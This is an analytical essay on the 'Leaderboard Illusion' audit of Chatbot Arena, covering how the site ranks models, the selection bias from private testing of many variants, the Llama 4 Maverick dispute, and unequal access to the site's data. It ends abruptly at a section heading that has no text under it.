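# "The Leaderboard Illusion": private testing, unequal data access and the reliability of Chatbot Arena rankings

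## How does Chatbot Arena rank models, and why was it audited?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators use the votes to calculate a score for each model and publish the scores as a leaderboard. The site began in 2023 as a university project. Its operators later took the name LMArena, and the company and the site are now both called Arena.

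In April 2025, a group led from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published an audit of Chatbot Arena (Singh, Nan et al., 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased models on the site and publish only the best score, and that the site divided its users' prompts and votes very unequally among companies. The site's operators disputed several of these findings. Much of the dispute depends on how the site converts votes into scores.

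### From a prompt to a score

The site's operators describe their method in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Each comparison is called a battle. A visitor asks whatever they like, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side. If the first answers don't decide the vote, the visitor can keep chatting, though conversations in the early data averaged only 1.3 turns. The visitor then picks a winner, calls a tie, or votes that "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. To keep the voting blind, the operators discard conversations that mention the name of a model or company.

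The operators chose pairs because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to mark answers on the same scale, and much easier to ask each of them which of two answers they prefer. But a plain tally of wins would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model *i* a strength β*i* and assumes that

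$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two strengths. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and each model is predicted to win half the time. The operators fit all the strengths at once by choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. They then multiply each strength by a constant and add a starting value to get an Arena score that looks like a chess rating.

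On the usual chess (Elo) scale, the constant is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174, and a model with a lead of *d* points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of winning. For a 50-point lead, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, so the chance is 1/1.75, or 57%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, so the weaker model wins more than a third of the time. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%, an advantage too small for any single user to notice.

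The leaderboard first used standard Elo ratings, which update after every game and so depend on the order of the games. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. For models that don't change, fitting all the votes at once gives a more stable estimate.

The published rank also accounts for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. For example, if one model scores 1300 and another 1315, each plus or minus 10, their intervals overlap, so the second model does not push the first down a place. Several models can therefore share first place.

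### What has to hold for the score to mean anything

Singh and colleagues base much of their case on three conditions behind the Bradley-Terry model. One is unbiased sampling, which means that the votes behind a score must be a fair sample of how the model performs. A provider (the company or laboratory that submits a model) breaks this condition if it tests several variants and publishes only the luckiest, even if every vote is honest. Showing some pairs of models more often than others does less harm to the score itself, because the method that Chiang and colleagues describe weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would show that pair. A pair shown ten times as often therefore does not carry ten times the weight.

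For the rankings to be reliable, the evaluation conditions must also stay constant. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two models that never met by using their results against other models. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, it ranks A above C. This inference fails if the match-ups test different things. In the audit's example, chess results would not justify a forecast about tennis. The mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena changed over time, with Russian rising from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that left the site early keeps a score earned on the old mix.

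Voters' judgments could change over time, as well as their prompts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters did become harsher, with the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. This is decent evidence that the relative judgments, on which the Arena score mainly depends, held steady. However, the result is an average over many pairs, so it could hide some models gaining from the extra Russian prompts and others losing.

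The last condition is that the network of battles is connected. However the models are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. If two groups never meet, or one wins every battle between them, no single set of finite strengths fits the votes best. Retiring old models reduces the number of battles linking the rest. Singh and colleagues demonstrate the danger with simulated battles and say that the real network could become disconnected, but they don't show that it had.

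### A university project becomes a scoreboard

Chatbot Arena was created by LMSYS, a collaboration among researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. It had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and more than three million votes by the time of the audit. The standard tests of the day were fixed sets of questions, many of them multiple choice, which could leak into training data and bore little resemblance to what people ask a chatbot. Chatbot Arena's users asked new questions every day, which made it harder, at least in principle, to prepare a model for the test. In The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the independent researcher Simon Willison called it "the most widely respected general benchmark because all of the other ones suck". Companies began to time announcements around their rankings, and the *Wall Street Journal* and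 Bloomberg wrote about the site's influence on the industry.

The launch of Llama 4 prompted that remark. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

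The "experimental chat version" that scored 1417 points was not the model that people could download. Elsewhere, Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality". Within days, the operators published more than 2,000 of its battles and issued a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), saying that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers." They said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. They promised to tighten their policies and to test the downloadable Maverick by the same voting.

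The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoticons in the published battles. It fell from second place to fifth when the leaderboard's style control setting, which is meant to discount length and formatting, was switched on. The downloadable version ranked much lower, and The Decoder found it in 32nd place on 12 April. The Decoder added that score differences between models were often marginal, so the gap in points may be smaller than a thirty-place drop suggests.

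The Verge noted that Meta had broken no explicit rule. A company spokesperson said that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants", and its head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert called the advertised results "fake". That is a little too strong, since real users voted for those answers, but they were voting on a model that customers could not get.

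Yann LeCun returned to the matter in January 2026, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview that The Decoder summarised in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he spoke as an insider who had not taken part in the work. His account is consistent with what Meta had already disclosed in its small print, but it does not support the rumour about test questions.

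The Llama 4 affair and the audit concern different faults, though people often confuse them. In April 2025 Meta advertised one model with another model's score. In the audit, Singh and colleagues mainly argue that a score can mislead even when the provider releases the exact model that earned it, if the provider chose that model as the best of many it had tested privately. Both faults involve Meta, to which they attributed 27 private variants in the run-up to the Llama 4 launch.

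### How the audit came about

The audit began months before Llama 4. In October 2024 Cohere submitted Aya Expanse, a model with downloadable weights, and its researchers noticed that the site seemed to show it in fewer battles than closed models. When they raised this with the operators in November, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants at once, an option that had not been offered to everyone. In December the operators published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate, and Singh and colleagues believe that their questions partly prompted it. The researchers still saw uneven sampling afterward, along with many models under code names, and decided to collect data systematically. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues give both this experience and the industry's interest in topping the leaderboard as reasons for the study.

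The auditors also competed on the leaderboard. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked for Cohere, which sells language models, or for Cohere Labs. The other five were at universities or at the Allen Institute for AI, which had its own models on the leaderboard. "The Leaderboard Illusion" lists the Cohere models that some of its authors had submitted, states that this experience prompted the study, and reports that the authors entered private variants themselves in early 2025 as an experiment. Despite this disclosure, Cohere still has an interest in the results, because several of the recommendations, such as fairer sampling for open-weight models, would help it directly. It is therefore sensible to ask whether an outsider could check each finding, which depends on the data source.

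| Data | Size | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle records, mostly public | about 2 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | changes in the mix of prompts |
| Public leaderboard snapshots | 14,300 records on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | each provider's share of battles, and removals |
| Prompts that reached Cohere's own models | 197,217 single-turn conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | how often prompts repeat |
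| Battles scraped from the site | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | private variants and sampling rates |

Together, the audit's datasets cover 42 providers. Anyone can download the leaderboard snapshots and repeat the calculations, but the prompt logs belong to Cohere. The headline total of two million battles has almost no bearing on private testing, because the operators appear to remove private variants from the data they release. The audit's analysis of private testing therefore depends on the 5,864 scraped battles.

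To collect them, the authors ran a script that opened about 150 battles a day and asked both models, "Who are you?" It then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The site discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected any model's score. The authors matched 64 private models to ten providers this way but could not identify the providers of another 14.

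A model's answer about who made it is only fair evidence of its origin. The model code-named "kronus" gave Llama and Meta as its identity 73 times, which is strong evidence, but two of the "unicorn-engine" variants on Meta's list did so only once each. Some of the Arena operators' own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other models, gave OpenAI or Google as their maker, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them by hand. Llama's weights are also public, so a version retrained by another company might give the same answer as one of Meta's. Singh and colleagues call the method approximate, and they published the code names and sample replies so that providers could correct mistakes.

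The timing also skews the count. The three months it covers included the run-up to Llama 4's release, so Meta was bound to come out on top, and companies with no launch due in early 2025 may look more restrained than they were. The authors also lacked the site's raw data. They could see that a private variant existed but not what it scored, and they could not test whether anyone had tried to rig the voting.

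NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published *The Leaderboard Illusion* later in 2025. The abstract has the same figures as the April version but no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI. Meta is now "one provider", and Google and OpenAI are "the top two providers".

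## How much did private testing raise scores?

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena's main board to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They traced three to OpenAI, including one that appeared only on the vision board, where users can include images in their prompts. Nvidia had two, and xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had one each. None of these came from an academic lab, and they could not identify the owners of another 14. Cohere had four on the main board, which Singh and colleagues count as part of their own study.

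A smaller scrape of about 500 battles on the vision leaderboard in March found 16 more Meta variants, bringing the total to 43. "The Leaderboard Illusion" states in one place that Meta tested all 27 of the main leaderboard variants in March alone, but the paper's own records show two of them, "frost" and "anonymous-engine-2", in battles in February.

These counts are probably too low. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had evaluated nine unreleased Cohere models since January, while the scrape found six across both boards. LMArena's count covers a slightly longer period, so the scrape may not have missed all three. LMArena also said that nine was two to three times the number for labs such as xAI and OpenAI. That implies at least three each, but the scrape found only one from xAI. LMArena did not dispute the figure for Meta.

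Private testing was also routine before 2025. In a spring 2025 anniversary post, *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations across all its leaderboards. Singh and colleagues point to one week in November 2024 when a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model displaced it six days later, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. They argue that Google could hardly have done this without testing several variants at once. The timing suggests this, but it doesn't show how many variants Google was testing.

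### Was the testing secret?

"The Leaderboard Illusion" refers in its abstract to "undisclosed private testing practices". The operators replied that their policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. Under LMSYS's version of 31 May 2024, a provider could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The model stayed in battles until its rating settled or the provider withdrew it. The operators then privately sent the provider the rating and up to 20% of the votes, and removed the model from the site. Only publicly available models would appear on the leaderboard.

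Anyone who read this policy could have known that companies tested models in private and that the scores of abandoned models would stay private too. But LMSYS described the testing of only a single model and did not mention how many variants a provider could test at the same time. Few readers would have guessed that one company might enter 27. The word "undisclosed" is therefore wrong about private testing itself, but fair about testing many variants in parallel. After the audit, the operators promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, and they added this to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* in mid-2025.

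The audit's word "retract" can also mislead, because it suggests that providers took down published scores. The private scores were never published. Providers could look at several of them and then decide which model to release.

LMArena answered the other charge, favouritism, by saying that any provider can submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger labs submit more because they build more. The Decoder quotes the operators as trying to satisfy all requests for testing "within our capacity". Singh and colleagues found no variants from academic labs and infer that only certain providers knew about the option. That is weak evidence, because university labs have fewer launches to prepare for. Cohere is a better example, because it learned about parallel testing late despite already having several models on the site. Even if LMArena never refused a request, providers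 that didn't know about the option couldn't ask for it.

### How much of a winning score is luck?

An Arena score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so luck affects it. If a provider tests one variant, luck is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. If the provider tests many and publishes the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection), it tends to pick a variant that was lucky. Singh and colleagues prove that this selection raises the expected score when the scores are independent and drawn from the same distribution. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one score falls at or below *x*. The highest of *N* scores falls at or below *x* only if all of them do, which has probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. This is smaller than *F*(*x*) unless *F*(*x*) is 0 or 1, so the best score is higher on average than a single score whenever the scores vary.

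The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, the authors derive a standard error, after *n* votes, of

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 3,000 votes, that is about 6.3 points. Now suppose a provider enters 50 identical copies of a model under different code names. They all have the same skill, so any lead the winner has is luck. This part of a chosen variant's score is its selection bias. Singh and colleagues approximate it as

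$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{2\ln N} = 6.34 \times 2.80 \approx 17.7 \text{ points}$$

The approximation overestimates the maximum for an *N* this small. The exact expected maximum of 50 draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points. The operators reported a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes in their own simulation. They describe it in *Feedback on Figure 7* as starting from real Chatbot Arena data. Ties may explain some of the remaining difference, because they make scores less noisy and the formula leaves them out.

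The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone would raise a score. A 14-point lead means winning only 52% of battles, but it is large compared with the uncertainty that the site publishes. A 95% confidence interval for a score based on 3,000 votes extends about 12 points each way. If a provider tests 50 identical copies of a model, there is a 72% chance that the best copy's score exceeds its true skill by more than 12 points. The winner's interval would therefore usually exclude its true score, because the calculation doesn't account for the provider choosing the copy with the highest score.

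### When the variants really differ

No company has a reason to enter 50 identical copies of a model. Real variants differ in their training, and some are better than others. To illustrate this case in an appendix, Singh and colleagues assume that the variants' true skills have a standard deviation of 20 points.

Differences in skill and noise in the votes together give the variants' scores a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The best of 50 variants should therefore score 2.25 × 21, or about 47 points, above the average variant. Skill accounts for 20²/(20² + 6.3²), or 91%, of the variance in scores and, on average, the same share of the winner's lead. So about 43 of the 47 points come from real skill on Chatbot Arena, and about 4 from luck.

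The same calculation works for other numbers of variants, again with 3,000 votes each:

| Variants tested | Lead of the best if all are identical (all luck) | Lead of the best if skill varies by 20 points | Of which skill | Of which luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Selection bias is smaller when the variants differ in skill, because a strong variant can win without much luck. For Meta's 27 variants, the bias would be about 13 points if they were all identical and about 4 with this spread of skill. Both figures apply if all 27 were candidates for a single release, but Meta launched two Llama 4 models and may have been testing versions of both.

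Singh and colleagues call the whole lead "bias", and this is where I think the appendix's argument fails.

 The formula they give for varied skills is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a gain of about 56 points from testing 50 variants, although the formula gives 59 with 3,000 votes and 56 with unlimited votes. The paper concludes from the 56 points that remain that selection bias never vanishes. But with unlimited votes every score would be exact, so the winner's score could not overstate its skill. The 56 points would be the winner's true lead over the average variant. The operators make this objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, writing that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

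The lead still gives a company an advantage over one that didn't test. Singh and colleagues simulate two families of models. The family with the lower average ranks higher on the leaderboard because its provider could test several variants, while the other provider could submit only one. Suppose lab A's variants average 1190 points and lab B's average 1200, both with the 20-point spread. If A tests 27 variants and B picks one at random, A's release will have a true skill of about 1228 and B's about 1200. The leaderboard then ranks the two released models correctly, but a reader who concludes that A is the better lab is wrong, because B's variants are better on average. In practice, B would have internal tests to guide its choice, so the gap would be smaller.

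### What fresh votes can and cannot correct

The operators' main defence is that voting continues after the provider chooses a variant. These fresh votes are unaffected by the luck that helped the variant win. If the site counts test votes and fresh votes equally, the bias falls in proportion to the test votes' share of the total. A 14-point bias from 3,000 test votes falls to 7 points after 3,000 fresh votes, and to 1.4 points after 27,000. The 43 points in the earlier example would remain, because they reflect real skill.

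The operators are right about the long run, but their point doesn't apply at launch. LMArena acknowledges that it used to list privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing". A model could therefore debut with a score based entirely on the votes its provider had used to choose it, just when the provider was most likely to advertise the result. The operators have since promised to mark some of these early scores as provisional.

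### The 100-point claim

The largest figure in the dispute is a gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing 10 variants. It came from a simulation in the first version of "The Leaderboard Illusion". Singh and colleagues drew each variant's true score from a normal distribution centred on 1200, without simulating battles or votes. They then took the highest score and averaged it over 100 runs for each number of variants.

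The operators correctly objected that the answer depended entirely on the spread the authors had chosen. The best of 10 normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. With that much spread, more than a quarter of all pairs of variants would be over 100 points apart, which is a lot for candidates for the same release. Because the authors drew true scores, the gain comes entirely from better models and not from luck.

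In the second version, the authors reduced the gain to about 50 points for 20 variants. They don't state the spread, but this gain implies about 27 points, much closer to the 20 in their worked example. However, they left the old claim of 100 points for 10 variants in the summary box and the main text. They also corrected the number of variants they attributed to Google to ten. The 100-point figure still circulates, but it is not a usable estimate of what happened on Chatbot Arena.

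### Two tests on the real site

In March 2025 the authors submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. They submitted only two to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena complained that Singh and colleagues had left out the confidence intervals it had given them. The higher score was 1069 plus or minus 27. LMArena gives the lower score as 1054, two points above the paper's figure, with an interval from 18 points below to 22 above. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the paper's 17-point gap is about one standard error of the difference, and two identical models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The experiment confirms that scores are noisy, which was not in dispute. It also overstates the effect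 on rank, because the site's published ranks take overlapping intervals into account. Singh and colleagues nevertheless kept the experiment in their NeurIPS slides as evidence that providers can raise their scores even with identical models.

The second test in "The Leaderboard Illusion" used two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's internal selection, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about two standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the variants were equally good. If the variants' true skill varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, it would occur about a quarter of the time. The result favours a real difference, though a single pair can't establish how large such differences usually are. The paper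 also describes the scores as "the extreme ends" of what the two models obtained, and the evidence is weaker if they were selected to show the widest gap.

The 32B test supports the idea that a company can gain a few dozen points by letting Chatbot Arena's voters choose among its final candidates. It doesn't show that the winning variant's score was inflated, because voters may really have preferred that variant.

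### Why hidden scores still matter

The operators first replied publicly that their policy stops providers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because the site publishes only the score of the model that the provider releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this reply disappointing. The rule prevents a company from releasing one model under another's score, but the company can still test dozens of models, release the top scorer and keep the other results hidden. He wrote that this means "the arena is very actively incentivizing models to game the system".

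He says Chatbot Arena's voters seem to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, which may have little to do with how good a model is. A company that picks the favourite among 27 variants may be picking the one with the most pleasing style, as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick suggested. This problem doesn't depend on luck, and fresh votes can't correct it because the new voters are likely to share the old voters' tastes. The operators see the same process as a benefit because it helps companies build models that people prefer. Which view is right depends on how well preferences in short, anonymous chats predict what people need from a model elsewhere, and neither side's simulations test this.

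Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its provider had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. LMArena defends its practice by saying that users can check the results of a public model but not those of a withdrawn one. That is a good reason not to rank withdrawn variants, but a footnote could still report their scores. With the scores of all 27 Meta variants, anyone could measure how much the variants really differed instead of assuming 20 points.

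## Who received Arena's data, and did it help them?

A company that tests 27 models on Chatbot Arena gets 27 scores and the prompts that users typed to those models. The prompts show what the site's voters tend to ask, which could help the company prepare its next model. Singh and colleagues argue that this data went mostly to a few large companies and that training on it could raise a model's rank.

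### Two ways to get the data

Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their own models, and Chatbot Arena sends prompts for those models through an API, an interface that lets other software use them. The companies can therefore record every prompt their models answer. They don't learn how users voted this way, because users vote after the models answer.

A provider could also ask the operators for data, and they would share up to 20% of the battles involving its models, including the votes but sometimes not the opponent's name. LMArena offered this openly to providers "who wish to improve their models". If another company hosted a developer's model, the developer had to rely on these requests and on public releases.

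Cohere got far more data through the API than on request. From November 2024 to April 2025, it logged 567,319 entries from Chatbot Arena, 13 times the 43,729 battles in the data it requested, which covered a full year. The two totals aren't strictly comparable because the logs include follow-up questions and prompts to three private variants.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much data each one kept. Singh and colleagues estimate the shares from the number of battles on the public leaderboard. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (downloadable, but with restrictions on use) received a combined 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%. Models from Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley together received less than 1%.

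These figures compare single companies with whole groups of models, which makes the gap hard to judge. Dividing each group's share by its number of models shows that the average proprietary model took part in about 1.4 times as many battles as the average open-weight model, and 2.4 times as many as the average open-source one.

The estimates understate the share of prompts each company could have seen. Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, and the percentages are shares of all deliveries. A company with 20% of the deliveries could have seen up to 40% of the prompts if its models never faced each other in a battle. The public counts also leave out private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

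LMArena and "The Leaderboard Illusion" differ over which models to call "open", but roughly agree on the numbers. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, while the paper, it said, had put their share at 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's own total to 38.6%.

### How often the site showed each model

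A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. If the site had 50 models in rotation and chose evenly, each would appear in 4% of battles. Singh and colleagues calculated peak rates from their scraped battles, using only days with at least 100. Some of the peaks were:

| Model | Provider | Status | Appearances that day | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enigma | Google | private | 52 of 152 | 34% |
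| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | public, proprietary | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| anonymous-test | xAI | private | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| gaia | Meta | private | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | public, open-weight | 24 of 182 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | public, open-weight | 16 of 151 | 11% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Cohere | public, open-weight | 6 of 148 | 4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Allen AI | public, open-weight | 6 of 175 | 3% |

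With samples this small, Allen AI's true rate that day could have been as high as 7%, and OpenAI's as low as 25%. Taking the highest of many daily figures also favours companies with many models, for the same reason that best-of-N selection does. But neither problem comes close to explaining a tenfold gap.

A model's licence doesn't explain it well either. Google's public models never rose above 11% in this data, while four of its private variants passed 20%. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone could download, peaked higher than any public Google model. The site seems to have favoured new or strong models. The audit's appendix describes a policy of giving extra weight to new models and to the top ten, although its main text calls the observed rates "often entirely inconsistent with the stated policy". Even a model that appeared to be new could be shown rarely. Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B, with March 2025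 in its version name, appeared in only 5 of 151 battles on 19 March.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, "to improve the user experience". That is a reasonable aim for a free website, but it isn't the best way to measure models. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a rule that would choose each pair of models according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty:

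$$P(a) \propto \sigma_a\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a+1}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of votes the pair already has, and σ measures how much its results vary. Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes gets about 32 times the weight of an equally variable pair with 1,000. A new model would still get many battles, but a top model with thousands of votes would get few. Singh and colleagues found no sign that the site was using the rule and recommended that the site adopt it.

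### Models that stopped appearing

A model that no longer appears in battles generates no new data. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles, while the operators listed only 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as "silently deprecated", meaning the site had cut their sampling rate to almost zero without announcing it.

That overstates the number of silent removals, because the 205 models include some the operators had officially retired. The percentages in the audit's appendix work out to about 38 official retirements and 167 silent removals. The figure of 167 also fits the paper's statement that 64% of the silently removed models were open, since that would be 107 of 167.

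"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that open models were "far more likely" to be removed, but the gap it reports is modest. It counts 80% of proprietary models as inactive, compared with 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. (The appendix suggests that the last two figures should be swapped.) At the proprietary rate, about 98 open models would have gone inactive instead of 109. Some of the difference may also come from open models being older or weaker, since the comparison doesn't adjust for age or strength.

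The gap was much larger for removals the site didn't announce, which affected about half of the proprietary models and about 87% of the open ones. One likely reason is that a company sometimes shuts down its own model, which forces the site to retire it, whereas an open model can stay on the site with almost no battles.

The retirement rule was hard for outsiders to check. The site could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not define "same series", and that many models ran on the site for free, so it was unclear which prices counted. LMArena accepted part of this criticism and promised to mark retired models.

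### How a removal can reorder the models that stay

Removing a model can also affect the scores of the others if users' prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues show this with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Most battles in the first half use task 1, on which D is weak and loses to B 90% of the time. Most in the second half use task 2, on which D beats B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time, but loses to A 80% of the time.

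If D stays throughout, its later wins pull B and C down, and A gains from beating a stronger D. If the site removes D halfway through, B and C keep the credit for their early wins over D, and A misses its later wins over D. B and C then rank higher than if D had stayed, and A ranks lower, although none of the three has changed.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses invented win rates in this example, and they don't fit the Bradley-Terry model even on a single task. On task 2, A beats D by odds of 4 to 1, and D beats B by the same odds. The model multiplies the two, so A should beat B by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. In the example, A wins only 50% of those battles, and 20% are ties. With results this inconsistent, the ranking depends partly on which pairs happen to meet, and that may account for some of the reordering. The example shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but not how much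 it distorted Arena's ranking. Chen and colleagues analyzed real votes and found no average trend in how often the stronger model won, which suggests a much smaller effect than in the example.

A second simulation restricts which of its seven models can battle each other, and the resulting ranking puts four of them in the wrong order. Only an unusual set of removals would break up the real network of battles in this way. Votes from a retired model's battles still count, so a new model stays linked to it as long as both have exchanged wins with some model that was on the site in between.

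### The same questions come back

Chatbot Arena's value as a test depends partly on its users asking new questions. To measure how new they were, Singh and colleagues examined the single-turn prompts sent to Cohere's models. They found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Repeats within the same month were more common. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

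Some of these repeats may come from how Cohere collected the data. It had several private variants on the site in March, and whenever two Cohere models were paired in a battle, it would log the same user's prompt twice. Arena's operators also remove duplicates from some of their data, so the most common questions may carry less weight in the scores than their frequency in the logs suggests. Even if every repeat is counted, more than nine in ten December prompts did not recur in Cohere's January logs.

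A company could learn more from the general mix of questions. Chatbot Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents, and its users leaned towards programming and puzzles. A published sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of languages also changed quickly, with Chinese falling from 16.4% of prompts in March 2024 to 6.2% the following January. Recent data would help a company match its training to what voters were asking, even if no question ever came up twice.

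### What the 112% gain measures

To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model. Each copy was trained on about 166,000 examples, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of them. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic subjects.

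| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "112%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of 26 percentage points that only brought the best copy level with Llama. The relative figure is so large because the first copy had such a low win rate. On the Elo scale, the gain is worth about 200 points. A model that started at 50% and gained the same 200 points would win about 76% of the time, a relative increase of only 53%.

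LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, and so "not representative of Chatbot Arena". That is a fair criticism of any claim about the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues had submitted other private variants to the site that spring, but they never entered these three copies, which would have tested such a claim directly. The site's own team did publish ArenaHard, though, and its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and could be weaker for one trained specifically on Arena data.

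Another possible explanation for the gain is that the Arena data contained better answers. Singh and colleagues say that the data consisted of "samples from Arena battles", but they don't say which models wrote the answers. Battles on the site often involved models much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter one. If the copies trained on those models' answers, they may have improved for that reason, and the source of the prompts may have mattered little. GPT-4o might also favour answers written in the style of OpenAI's models, and the training data could have included some of those models' answers. In a fairer comparison, one strong model would answer both the Arena prompts and a set of real prompts from another chatbot, and a copy would be trained on each set. Without that comparison, we can't tell why this mixture of data helped on ArenaHard.

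"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses MMLU scores to argue that the improvement was specific to Arena. The scores suggest that the copies didn't gain academic knowledge, but a model learns most of that earlier in its training, and further training on conversations would rarely change it much. The copies may well have become better at answering people's questions outside Arena, which MMLU doesn't measure. The paper calls the result "overfitting", which normally means doing well on familiar material and worse on everything else, but the MMLU scores show little decline, since the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points.

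The experiment also seems to weaken the argument about unequal shares. Of the 26 points gained, 19 came with the first 30% of Arena data, about 50,000 examples. The operators had already published 106,000 battles from the summer of 2024, including the prompts. If the result holds, a small lab could get much of the benefit from public data, and a company with a million prompts might gain little more. The company's main remaining advantage would be newer prompts.

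### Did companies train on it, and would that be unfair?

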